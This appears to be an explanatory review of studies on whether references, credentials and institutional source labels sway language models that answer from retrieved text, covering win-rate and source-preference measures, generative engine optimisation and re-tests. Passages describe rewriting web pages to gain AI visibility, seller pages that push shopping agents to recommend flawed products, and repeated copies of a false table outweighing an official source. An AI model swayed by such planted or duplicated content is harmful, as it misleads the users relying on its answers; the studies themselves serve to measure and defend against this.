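# Do references, credentials and institutional names make language models believe a passage?

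## What is an authority cue, and how can its effect on a model be measured?

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues. Many products built on such models, especially search assistants, look up documents relevant to the user's question, add them to the model's input and have the model answer from them. The documents usually carry some sign of their source or support, such as a cited study, a professor's name or a health agency's name at the top of the page. People use these signs to decide what to trust. Researchers have tested whether language models respond to them too, and the results conflict.

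An *authority cue* indicates who stands behind a claim without adding to the claim's content. *Authority bias* is the shift in a model's answer caused by the cue rather than the content. This shift is not necessarily a mistake. A civil registry is more likely than an anonymous account to have someone's date of birth right, so it may be sensible for a model to favour the registry. But anyone can type a registry's name at the top of a page. *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses "authority bias" differently, to mean a model's tendency to favour what the user tells it over what the database contains.

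### Retrieval and conflicting knowledge

Engineers call the look-up arrangement *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the name, combined a model's *parametric knowledge* with a searchable collection of documents. Parametric knowledge is what the model retains from training in its numerical parameters. An operator can inspect or replace the documents without retraining the model. In *grounded question answering*, the model is instructed to answer from the supplied passages rather than from its parametric knowledge.

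A *knowledge conflict* arises when a fetched document disagrees with a model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, or when two fetched documents disagree. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls the first a *context-memory conflict* and the second an *inter-context conflict*. The survey also covers conflicts within the model's own memory, which show up when the same question in different words gets different answers. A context-memory conflict can occur because the document is newer than the training data, for example when it names a new prime minister, or because the document is wrong, by accident or by design. An authority cue could matter in the first two kinds of conflict. It may lead a model to abandon a correct answer for one in a false document, or to favour one of two opposing documents.

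*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduces ConflictingQA, a dataset of real web pages that contradict each other. On aspartame and cancer, one page reports an observational study that found a 13% higher cancer risk among heavy users of artificial sweeteners, and quotes a named professor of biology. The opposing page quotes trade-association officials who attack the International Agency for Research on Cancer as "not a food safety body". Pages like these contain both authority cues and evidence, so an experimenter has to separate the two to measure the effect of the cues.

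### Four kinds of cue

Studies of "credibility" often group together signals that differ in who supplies them and where they appear in the input. The table shows one claim in a plain version and in four versions with a cue. The claim and every name in it are invented.

| Version | What the model reads |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | Heating the soil at night makes greenhouse tomatoes ripen earlier. |
| In-text reference | Harland and Moss showed in 2019 that heating the soil at night makes greenhouse tomatoes ripen earlier. |
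| Credential | According to Dr Ruth Harland, professor of horticulture, heating the soil at night makes greenhouse tomatoes ripen earlier. |
| Attribution | Source: National Institute for Crop Research. Heating the soil at night makes greenhouse tomatoes ripen earlier. |
| Look of a scholarly paper | Night-time soil heating and fruit ripening. Abstract: Heating the soil at night makes greenhouse tomatoes ripen earlier. Keywords: soil heating, ripening, tomato. |

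An *in-text reference* is a passage's appeal to other work. Whoever writes the passage can easily add one. A model without a search tool cannot look the reference up, so it may be unable to tell a *fabricated citation* (one made up for an experiment in the form of a real one) from a genuine one unless it remembers the relevant literature. The word "showed" in the example also suggests that somebody ran a study, which is slightly more information than a name alone would give.

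A *credential* is a person's title, profession or level of expertise. It can be as small as "Dr.", "Prof." or "PhD". In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) added one of these to one of two invented names, and "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Ms." to the other.

*Attribution* is a label outside the passage's argument that identifies the publisher or speaker. In a deployed system, the software that assembles the input typically adds this label, though a dishonest website can pose as an agency. The look of a scholarly paper is harder to define because it depends on layout and register. Two of the edits that Wan and colleagues tried, rewriting the text in technical language and in a more objective tone, approximate this look, but they don't add an abstract or keywords.

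These distinctions explain part of the disagreement between studies. Wan and colleagues found that adding references did little to make models believe a passage, but they had removed web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so their models saw almost no attribution. Schuster and colleagues, who varied the attribution and included no in-text references, found that models consistently preferred institutional sources.

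### The human research behind the hypothesis

The idea that a name alone can change minds is much older than language models. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four short articles on current controversies, each with its author or periodical named at the end. Some students saw an article under a name most of them trusted, and others saw the same article under a name most of them distrusted. For example, a piece on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

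The study measured net opinion change, which is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the share in which the student moved away. It was 23.0% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted names. Students answered 84.0% of the factual quiz questions correctly with trusted names and 81.5% with distrusted ones, so the name affected what they accepted much more than what they learned. The effect varied by topic. On submarines, net change was 36.0% under trusted names and zero under distrusted names, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist's name was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine's. The main analysis covers only the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

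According to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook figure drawn from the same data, the source no longer mattered after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had come to separate the content from its source. A model that answers from retrieved text has the claim and the source's name together in its input, so the immediate result is the closer parallel.

B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng carried the question over to computers in 1999, and *Persuasive Technology* sorts the credibility of websites into four types:

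- Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as the idea that a domain ending in .org is respectable.
- Reputed credibility comes from third parties, as when a magazine gives the site an award.
- Surface credibility comes from first impressions, for instance a professional design.
- Earned credibility grows out of first-hand experience over time.

Schuster and colleagues tested presumed credibility with government agencies, newspapers, social media accounts and private individuals, and reputed credibility with newspaper circulation and follower counts. They tried to exclude surface credibility, which includes the look of a scholarly paper, by putting all their facts into plain tables. Earned credibility has no obvious counterpart in an experiment where an invented source appears only once.

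### What "belief" means in these experiments

Schuster and colleagues caution that models can pick up human credibility preferences from training text without having preferences themselves. Researchers in this literature use "belief" as shorthand for something they can record, and they record different things.

The simplest measure is which of two opposing passages the model's Yes or No answer agrees with. A finer one is the probability that the model gives each answer, and how far it shifts when the cue is added. In tests of single claims, the researcher records a verdict such as true or false. These tests have no opposing passage, so the cue competes with the model's parametric knowledge. For an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two, the measure is its preference. For research agents, models that search, read and write over many steps, it is the conclusion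 adopted in the final report. This conclusion is the hardest outcome to code, because a report can mention a false document without accepting it.

A model's own statements about a source's credibility are weak evidence of how a credibility cue will affect its answers, so the two measures below both rely on behaviour. Wan and colleagues asked a model to rate the credibility of each paragraph in isolation, from one to five, and found little correlation between the ratings and which paragraphs swayed its answers. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models to pick the more credible of two sources, with no facts attached, in 15 matchups each. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference ran in the same direction as the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction.

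### Win rate

Wan and colleagues took each question with a set of passages for Yes and a set for No, and showed the model one passage from each side at a time. The *win rate* of a passage p is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agrees with p:

```
WR(p) = (pairings in which the answer agrees with p)
        / (all pairings of p with opposing passages)
```

Each opposing passage counts twice, once with p first and once with p second. Wan and colleagues kept p only if it had at least five different opposing passages.

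In an invented example, a passage for Yes is paired with six opponents in two orders, which makes 12 pairings, and the model answers Yes in 6 of them, a win rate of 50%. The experimenter adds a reference to the passage and runs the 12 pairings again. The model now answers Yes in 7, and the win rate rises to about 58%. This eight-point rise comes from one changed answer. With the minimum of five opponents, one changed answer changes the win rate by ten points. The win rate of one passage therefore means little, and conclusions have to come from averages over many passages.

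### Source preference

Schuster and colleagues used a finer instrument. Their model reads two tables about a fictional person, say Sarah Kim, a small business owner, which agree on everything except her date of birth. The question asks for the date, and the options are A (the date in one table) and B (the date in the other). In the baseline input, C, neither table has a source. In the second input, C′, the tables carry labels: the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights on one, perhaps, and a social media user on the other. The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to the tokens "A" and "B", rescale the two so that they sum to one, and subtract:

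```
P(A | C) = raw(A | C) / ( raw(A | C) + raw(B | C) )

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)
```

SP is the *source preference* for that pair of tables. A positive value means that the label on table A helped table A's answer more than the label on table B helped table B's answer. Because the measure is relative, a registry can score high against an anonymous account and near zero against another registry. To compare two types of source, the researchers average SP over all 7,440 pairs of tables.

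Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without labels the model gives "A" a raw probability of 0.468, "B" 0.432, and other tokens the remaining 0.1. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives P(A | C) = 0.468 / 0.900 = 0.52. Adding the registry's name to table A raises this to 0.61, so the source preference is 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. If, with the tables swapped, the name raises the probability of the same answer from 0.40 to 0.45, the average preference over the two orders is seven points.

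The two measures can give different results for the same model. In the example, the model favours A both before and after the label appears, so in that order a win rate would show no effect. A much smaller move, from 0.49 to 0.51, would change the answer. Over hundreds of pairings, some will start near 0.5, so the win rate reflects part of a real shift, but it can miss much of it if the model strongly favours one passage in most pairings. The finer measure requires access to the model's probabilities. With closed models such as GPT-4, Wan and colleagues had to rely on a printed Yes or No.

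### What has to stay fixed

Both measures compare a run with the cue to a run without it, and the comparison is worth something only if nothing else changes.

Content is the hardest thing to keep constant. If the new sentence in the tomato passage mentions a trial of 400 plants, the model receives evidence as well as an authority cue. Wan and colleagues told an early Anthropic model, Claude v1 Instant, to add references without changing the underlying content, so their comparison depends on how well it followed that instruction. Schuster and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the label over an otherwise identical table. They also used fictional people and places, so no model could have learned about them in training, and checked that the competing values were equally plausible. Without labels, the 13 models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time.

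Models respond strongly to relevance. Wan and colleagues raised a passage's win rate just by adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question. A reference whose title repeats the question's wording could have the same effect without any authority effect. To check, they measured the longest run of words that each edited passage shared with the question. It averaged 6.89 words with the opening sentence and 2.38 with the added references, so the references brought in little of the question's wording.

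Any edit also makes the passage longer or at least different, so Wan and colleagues appended "Thanks for reading!" to the passage as a baseline for every other edit. If this sign-off also raises the tomato passage from 6 wins to 7, the reference itself has had no effect. Similarly, circulation figures might work merely as large numbers. Schuster and colleagues tested this by relabelling the same figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared.

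The order of the passages can also affect which one a model believes. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), seven models showed a consistent bias towards the earlier evidence, whereas *MillStone* (2025) summarises 2024 results from Su and colleagues in which larger models favoured the later pieces. Because experimenters can't correct for a bias whose direction they don't know, they usually run every pair in both orders. This keeps position bias from looking like an effect of the cue, but it can also hide a real effect, since a model that always sides with the first passage gives every passage a 50% win rate, with or without a cue. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (a rank correlation of −0.4), and they conclude that their estimates are, if anything, too low.

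## Does adding references to a passage make a model side with it?

Wan and colleagues tested this question most directly. Adding references to a passage had little effect on its win rate, but adding an opening sentence about the question raised it. How far this result can be relied on depends on how they chose and edited the passages.

### How ConflictingQA sets passages against each other

The researchers wanted unambiguous questions with conflicting answers on the web. They had GPT-4 write yes/no questions in 191 categories, from oncology to etiquette, and removed duplicates by hand. Typical questions are "Are electric cars really green?" and "Do older people need less sleep?"

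A smaller model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then turned each question into statements supporting Yes and statements supporting No, and the researchers collected the top 20 Google results for each side. A search for "aspartame is safe" also returns pages arguing that it is dangerous, so two models (Claude v1 Instant and GPT-4) labelled the answer each page supports. Wan and colleagues kept only the pages where the two labels matched. From each page they took the stretch of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) that a retrieval model scored as closest to the question, and they dropped pages whose best stretch scored low.

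For the last filter, the model under test read each passage next to a dummy page with the words "This website has no text". If the model's answer differed from the passage's labelled answer, the researchers discarded the passage, so the final dataset differs from model to model. For LLaMA-2 Chat, an open model from Meta, it held 238 questions and 2,208 passages, with an average length of 365 words. Of these passages, 912 had the five or more opponents needed to calculate a win rate. The model had sided with every remaining passage when nothing opposed it, so the experiment measures which of two such passages it sides with when they conflict.

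In some of the paper's conflicting pairs, the passages don't contradict each other. For "Are Coral snakes found in Africa?", the Yes passage says that Old World coral snakes live in Africa, and the No passage lists places in the southern United States where coral snakes live. A reader can believe both passages and still answer Yes. In another pair, one passage reports a heart risk from the sweetener erythritol, and the other calls a different sweetener, xylitol, safe for diabetics. In pairs like these, the answer depends little on which source the reader trusts, so adding a reference can do little to change it.

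### Ten edits and a control

Before editing any passages, Wan and colleagues looked for properties of the originals that correlated with a high win rate. They found no such correlation for readability or the number of different words, but similarity between passage and question, measured with the same retrieval model, correlated strongly with win rate in four of the five models. GPT-4 was the exception, which may be noise because its sample for this analysis contained only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the others.

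A correlation can't show what changing a passage would do, so the researchers then made six edits to the passages' style and four to their relevance. The last column of the table gives the average length of the longest run of words that an edited passage shares with the question.

| Edit | Change to the passage | Shared run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add Science Reference | Adds references to scientific sources | 2.38 |
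| Add Contact Info | Appends an invented author's name and phone number | 2.41 |
| Add More Info | Adds six sentences on the general topic that don't bear on the question | 2.46 |
| Rewrite Confidence | Makes each sentence sound certain | 2.17 |
| Rewrite Technical Language | Uses technical vocabulary | 1.97 |
| Rewrite Objective | Uses a more objective tone | 2.15 |
| Question Prefix | Opens with "The following text is about the question:" and the question | 6.89 |
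| Rewrite Relevance | Emphasises the sentences that answer the question and adds keywords from it | 5.08 |
| Add Single Sentence | Adds one sentence that makes the passage's answer obvious | 3.64 |
| Keyword Stuffing | Adds sentences with keywords related to the question | 2.47 |

Claude v1 Instant carried out all of these except Add Contact Info and Question Prefix, which are fixed additions.

Compared with the control sign-off, "Thanks for reading!", the stylistic edits had a neutral to negative effect, while the relevance edits raised win rates. Wan and colleagues list references, extra information and a confident tone among the features that did not help. They give the effect sizes only in a chart, so the directions are more reliable than any sizes read from it. They conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility.

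Of the four relevance edits, Question Prefix supports this conclusion best because it leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. Add Single Sentence is weaker evidence because the added sentence can itself assert the answer. In the example, the question is whether making bottled water uses more water than the bottle contains, and the added sentence states outright that it does. The edited passage could win just because it asserts its answer more plainly.

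### How far the result reaches

The reference edit may have been a weak version of the cue. Claude received the passage and an instruction to include references to scientific sources, but not the question, so it could attach a reference to any sentence. In a passage on whether coral snakes live in Africa, for example, a citation might support a remark about their venom. The instructions for Rewrite Relevance and Add Single Sentence included the question, and those for Add Single Sentence also included the desired answer. This difference may explain part of the gap between references and relevance. A fairer comparison would place a reference directly after the sentence that answers the question.

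Claude also sometimes changed the underlying content, although the instruction told it not to. In a printed example of the objective rewrite, the original chatty passage claims that a desk phone is "probably more secure than a cell phone". Claude weakened this to say that landlines "may offer more secure communication", and added a new reason, that hackers have not targeted them as actively. If the reference edit caused similar changes, its neutral to negative result mixes the effect of the references with the effect of a changed text. The sign-off can't correct for this, since it only adds three words. A stricter control would have had Claude rewrite the passage with no particular aim.

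The question prompt also matters. It labeled the passages "Website 1" and "Website 2" and told the model to answer Yes or No using only the information in the text. Wan and colleagues included this restriction to keep the models' own opinions from affecting the result. However, a reference is useful mainly to a reader with outside knowledge, such as whether the journal exists and has a good reputation, so a model that follows the instruction literally has less reason to give the reference any weight. *MillStone*, a 2025 test of how readily models change their position on controversial issues, raises a broader objection, rejecting ConflictingQA because that dataset's prompts "may strongly bias the response". This objection is less damaging when measuring the effect of an edit, because the prompt is the same with and without the edit. The prompt could still hide an effect, though, if it pushed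 answers so far to one side that no reference could change them.

For simplicity, the researchers edited only passages that support Yes. A model's general bias toward Yes affects the edited and control passages alike, so it doesn't by itself produce a false effect. But the experiment doesn't show whether references would help passages that support No. Supporting No is often harder because it requires showing that something is absent.

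The study tested five models from 2023: GPT-4, LLaMA-2 Chat, Claude v1 Instant, and the 13-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Vicuna and WizardLM. Of the ten edits, Add Contact Info is the closest to attribution, but an unknown name with a phone number includes no institution or credential. The finding is therefore about in-text references, in older models that were instructed to stay within the text.

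### References and visibility in generated answers

Another line of research from almost the same time seems to contradict Wan and colleagues. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term *generative engine optimisation* for rewriting a web page so that AI search products feature it more prominently in their answers. They reported that adding citations, quotations and statistics raised a page's visibility considerably.

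Their test set contains 10,000 queries, with 1,000 reserved for the final test. The queries range from real searches on Bing and Google to essay questions from an Oxford college. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each query from the text of the top five Google results and was told to cite the supporting page after every sentence. The researchers picked one of the five pages at random, rewrote it in nine ways, and compared each version with the original.

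They measured *visibility*, for which the simplest figure is the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite the page. The main figure also gives early sentences more weight, because people are more likely to read them:

```
weighted words(page) = sum over sentences citing the page of
                       words in sentence × e^(−position / N)

visibility(page)     = weighted words(page)
                       / weighted words of all pages
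```

N controls how fast the weight falls. If a sentence cites several pages, they split its words equally.

An invented answer about the greenhouse tomatoes shows how visibility differs from belief. It has four sentences of 20 words each. The first two describe and cite a grower's guide that recommends heating the soil at night. The last two cite a trial that found no difference and conclude that heating probably doesn't help. By plain word count, each page has 50%. With N set to 4, the four sentences have weights of 1, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.47, so the guide gets 62% and the trial 38%. The guide is more visible, but a win rate would count it as the loser because the answer concludes against its advice.

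Wan and colleagues make the same distinction: Aggarwal and colleagues maximise how much of an answer comes from a page, whereas ConflictingQA tests whether the answer changes. Most queries in the optimisation study don't have two opposing answers. Its best-known example is "What is the secret of Swiss chocolate". One page already stated how many kilos of chocolate the Swiss eat, and the rewrite added a credit to a survey by an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group". The page's visibility rose by 132.4%, but this didn't require any other page to be wrong.

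The table below shows the results for the most relevant rewrites. The last two columns come from a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine. *Impression* is a score from GPT-3.5, which rated seven aspects of a page's presence in the answer, including how much the answer relies on the page. Aggarwal and colleagues rescaled the score to have the same average as visibility.

| Version of the page | Visibility, GPT-3.5 | Impression, GPT-3.5 | Visibility, Perplexity | Impression, Perplexity |
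| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 19.3 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| References added | 24.6 | 21.9 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 32.1 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| More fluent | 24.7 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.9 | 25.9 | 30.6 |

Adding references raised visibility from 19.3 to 24.6, a relative gain of about 27%. The "up to 40%" gain in the paper's abstract, which marketing material often repeats, comes mainly from adding quotations.

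The gain from references probably doesn't come from authority. On GPT-3.5, polishing the prose without adding any source gave almost the same two scores as adding references. Polishing even scored slightly higher, 22.9 against 22.5, on the part of the impression score that rates how far the answer relies on the page. If references worked through authority, they should have scored higher than a rewrite that only improves the grammar. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested a rewrite in a more authoritative tone, designed to sound persuasive. It did worse than both on visibility, and they report no significant improvement from it.

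The Perplexity test is less favourable still. It covered 200 queries, and the researchers uploaded the pages as files because Perplexity didn't let users choose the web addresses it reads. Adding references raised visibility by about 11% but cut the impression score, the measure that comes closest to a page's influence, from 24.7 to 19.0, a fall of 23%. Every other rewrite in the table raised that score. The row for references appears only in the paper's appendix, while the main text presents adding references as one of the methods that carry over to Perplexity.

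A further experiment rewrote all five pages at once. When every page gained references, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility on average, and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. The shares shifted even though having references no longer distinguished one page from another. The references may have given the model more to quote from pages it would otherwise have passed over. The percentages also exaggerate the change for low-ranked pages, because a page that starts with a small share can double it with a sentence or two.

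The method did not require the added material to be true, so a page could gain visibility from a statistic that the rewriting model had made up. Martinez (2026) lists this among the paper's main limitations in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies in this field. A statistic or quotation adds new content whether it is true or false, so the larger gains in the table come partly from apparent evidence and are only loosely relevant to the question of authority cues.

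### What the re-tests found

No one seems to have published a rerun of ConflictingQA's reference edit on newer models. Existing re-tests cover the optimisation study instead, and the largest found no benefit from added references.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) reused the original rewriting prompts on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. It covers three question-answering domains (general web questions, news and debates) and three product-recommendation domains (retail goods, video games and books). GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small commercial models from 2024, answered the queries. The outcome was citation rank, meaning how early in the answer the model cites the rewritten document compared with the original version.

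In GPT-4o-mini, adding references moved a document by between −0.15 and +0.04 places on average, depending on the domain. Moving the unedited document to the top of the model's input raised it by between 0.70 and 2.77 places. Three of the 54 combinations of rewriting method and domain showed a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendation, and none of the three involved adding references. In Haiku, no rewrite produced a significant gain in any domain. The debate questions are most like ConflictingQA because their documents take opposing sides. On those questions, references moved a document down by 0.15 places in GPT-4o-mini and up by 0.06 in Haiku. Both changes are small compared with the standard deviation across individual documents, which was more than one place.

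Haiku cited retail descriptions with added references about half a place later than the originals. Nearly every other rewrite also moved retail descriptions later, by 0.29 to 0.82 places, so the references were probably not the cause. Being rewritten by a model seems to hurt a passage in some settings. This gives some support to the idea that Claude's rewriting in ConflictingQA could have masked a small benefit from references. But rewriting can't fully explain the ConflictingQA result, because Claude also rewrote the passages for Rewrite Relevance, which was among the changes that raised win rates. Puerto and colleagues tested only for improvements, so their significance tests can't show whether any of the losses are real.

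Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two optimisation studies to the metric. They argue that the order of a model's citations measures which document it prefers, while a word count doesn't. The published figures don't support their further claim that the two papers agree because the position-adjusted scores in the earlier study show a general decrease. With references, the position-adjusted score rises from 19.3 to 24.6, nearly the same proportional gain as in the unadjusted word count (19.5 to 24.9).

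The metric may still explain part of the difference, because a page with references offers more material to repeat, so a model can devote more words to it without citing it any earlier. The models and documents also differ, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Martinez treats the two sets of results as compatible because they measure different outcomes, and concludes that general rewriting recipes transfer poorly between settings. He rates the evidence for an authoritative tone as "weak and unstable", and the evidence for checkable figures, definitions and comparisons that a model can extract from a page as moderate to strong. References are a mixed case, since some supply such material and others are only decoration.

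A much larger experiment on newer models shows that citation order has a problem too. *What Gets Cited* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sources at a time and recorded which one the answer cited first. Over 252,000 trials, it tested 18 factors. One was the order of the sources, and the other 17 were tested with the sources in both orders. In every model, the odds of being cited first were at least 1,795 times higher for the source listed first than for the source listed second. When little else separates two sources, a model evidently cites them in the order it read them. Citation order is then a poor guide to preference, and a null result for references on this measure doesn't rule out an effect on what the model concludes. According to Martinez, relevance to the query and position were the two strongest factors in the experiment. The relevance result agrees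 with Wan and colleagues, who used older models and measured a different outcome.

Almost all of this work also starts from documents that the search has already found. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed set of retrieved documents as the standard protocol for comparing methods. This isolates a model's response to the text, including any references, but doesn't measure whether an edit changes the page's chance of reaching the model. SAGEO Arena, a benchmark that Martinez reviews, included the search step, with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Optimising only the body text of a page lowered its presence in the top 20 search results by about 9%, its presence in the top ten after re-ranking (a second, finer sorting) by 16%, and its final citations by 6%. These figures cover body rewrites in general, not references specifically, but they mean that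 a gain measured on a fixed set of pages could disappear or become a loss in a complete search product.

*SafeGEO* comes closer to measuring belief than the other optimisation studies, because it looks at which products a model recommends. It tested 22 kinds of rewritten seller pages on AI shopping agents, in 600 cases where the promoted product had a flaw. The rewrites increased the rate at which agents recommended flawed products by up to 83.2%. Warnings in the agents' instructions and structured checks of the evidence reduced this effect by up to 39.2%, but the agents still did worse than they had with the original pages. Text on a page can evidently change what a model decides as well as how much it quotes. However, the 22 variants combine many techniques, so the overall figure doesn't show how much an added reference contributes.

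## Does naming an agency, newspaper or journal as the source change which passage a model believes?

Naming a source changes which passage a model believes when nothing else separates the two. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models on paired tables, and all 13 gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. The effect of a name is harder to establish when the passages also differ in content. Studies with real newspapers, journals and websites help, but most record which item a model picks or cites, which is a looser measure than which claim it accepts.

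### Invented agencies, newspapers and usernames

The facts come from NeoQA, a collection of fictional people, buildings, organisations and events that other researchers built to test models on unfamiliar material. Schuster and colleagues took 373 of these entities and altered one attribute at a time. They changed numbers by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year, and had a language model propose alternatives for attributes such as a person's profession. One of the team checked every alternative by hand and removed implausible ones, such as a married child.

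The researchers also assembled the sources from parts. Each newspaper's name combines a fictional town with a common American newspaper title, such as the Herald. Social media users have random usernames like the ones Reddit suggests, such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals have common American first names and surnames. When asked to sort the names by type, each model got at least 98% right. The models come from four open families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and have between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

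In the first comparison, one table had a source and the other carried the words "No source available". All 13 models shifted towards the table with a source, whichever of the four types it was, even a random username. In the second comparison, the two tables had different types of source. Government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. No model had circular preferences, such as favouring agencies over newspapers, newspapers over individuals and individuals over agencies. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

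Most effect sizes appear only in charts, but exact figures are available for one small model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Naming a government agency moved its answers by 29.6 percentage points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user. For this model, having a source mattered far more than the source's credibility. Larger models may behave differently.

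The words "No source available" may themselves make a model less likely to believe a table. When the researchers removed them, along with any mention of sources in the instructions, the preference for labelled tables weakened and naming an individual had mixed effects. They consider this version less reliable, because an unlabelled table may have a source that the prompt leaves out. But this is probably the more common situation in a retrieval system, where a page of unknown origin usually comes with no notice that its source is missing.

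Within a single type of source, all the models tended to favour the more popular one. For example, one newspaper might have a circulation between 100 and 5,000 and its rival between 25,000 and 600,000, and the researchers set up a similar contrast in social media followers. Personal details had much less effect. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women, older people, and newspapers from the same region as the person or place in the table.

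The weak result for titles may not hold in other settings. The tables list facts such as eye colour, marital status and the capacity of a building, and a professor is no more likely than anyone else to know a stranger's eye colour. A title could have more effect when the claim is in the expert's own field.

In a side experiment, the two labels were "User" and "AI Assistant". The smaller models tended to favour the assistant and the larger ones the user, except that the Gemma models always favoured the user. This only partly agrees with Li and colleagues, who found that models favour information from the user over information from the database.

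### The same table twice

A retrieval system usually returns more than two documents, and some of them may repeat each other. To test whether the preference for government sources holds in that case, Schuster and colleagues set one government table against conflicting information from social media and gave the social media side extra support in three ways. For each way, they report a *gap*, the absolute difference between the source preference with and without the extra support, averaged over the 13 models.

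| Social media side | What the extra support adds | Average gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | A second source and a second copy | 33.90 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | A second copy only | 30.04 |
| Two users named above one table | A second source only | 6.17 |

All the models switched to the social media side when the table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. They stayed with the government agency when one table appeared under two users. Repeating the table adds about 30 points, while a second user who agrees adds roughly four to six. The second user should have the larger effect, because repeating the same user's table adds no evidence. A second user's agreement adds some, though the two may have copied each other.

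Two unattributed copies of a table also usually beat a single table with a source label, which reverses the result of the first comparison. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither side had a source, so the labels still had some effect.

This limits how much naming an authoritative source can sway a model in practice. A false story that appears on several websites may reach the model several times, and these results suggest the extra copies could outweigh an official denial that appears once. The researchers connect their finding to a 2024 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, about a Moscow-based network whose propaganda had reached Western AI tools. They note that removing duplicates would solve the problem in their own tables but is much harder in a real system. Instructing models to ignore repetition helped only partly, and fine-tuning one small model helped more.

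### Asking a model which source it trusts

Asking a model which sources it finds credible would take much less work than measuring its answers on thousands of pairs. The two methods usually pointed in the same direction, but they gave opposite results in 38 of the 195 comparisons described earlier.

The reversals came mostly from models that had been outliers. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when they answered from the tables, and both switched when the researchers asked them directly. Agreement between the models rose from 0.59 to 0.77 under direct questioning.

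A likely reason is that the direct question is only about credibility, and training text contains plenty of opinion on whether officials are more reliable than strangers. In the table task, the source is a few words in a heading and the question is about a date of birth. The effect of those words on the answer depends on how the model weighs them against the rest of the input, such as the order of the tables, and this weighting doesn't have to match the opinion the model gives when asked directly. Schuster and colleagues don't test this explanation. Someone who audits a system by asking it about sources will usually get the direction of its preference right but overestimate the strength, and will get the direction wrong in about one comparison in five.

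### How much the design decides

The models had to choose between two answers, with no good reason in the input to choose either. To check whether this forced choice produced the preferences, the researchers repeated the main comparison with a third option, "Can't be answered". This is arguably the correct answer when the tables have no sources, but nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less. The three larger Qwen models and the largest Llama gave it between 30% and 59%. Adding the sources barely changed these figures in most models. Eleven of the 13 models ranked the source types in the same order as before, so the forced choice didn't create the ranking.

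The combined ranking across all models also stayed the same when the researchers replaced the letters A and B with numbers and when they reworded the instructions. Individually, 12 of the 13 models kept their original order with the numbers, but only eight did in the version that played down the sources.

The experiments have other limits. The researchers read the answer probabilities directly, so no model reasoned before answering. Reasoning could strengthen the effect of a label if the model considered that a registry should have accurate dates of birth, and it could weaken the effect of repetition if the model noticed that two of the tables were identical. The plain tables also don't resemble web pages, the names and newspaper titles are American, and all the text is in English.

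I think the biggest limit in applying these results to the open web is that the source label doesn't have to compete with other cues.

 Averaged over both orders, the unlabelled answers split almost evenly, and a small push is most visible there. Suppose, as a simplification, that a government label adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of an answer:

```
log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

label's push:        log-odds(0.60) − log-odds(0.50) = 0.41
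no other evidence:   0.50 → 0.60
strong evidence
against the answer:  0.05 → 0.07
```

The same label adds ten points in the first case and two in the second, where the answer doesn't change. These figures are invented, but they show how a model can have a strong preference between identical tables and a weak one between real passages.

### When the passage contains the right answer

Because the facts are invented, the models also can't have learned them in training. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) instead used real science questions from the SciQ dataset, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 67% right without any evidence. The paper starts from Bayesian epistemology, which treats a belief as a degree of confidence that evidence should raise or lower, and that stronger evidence should raise further.

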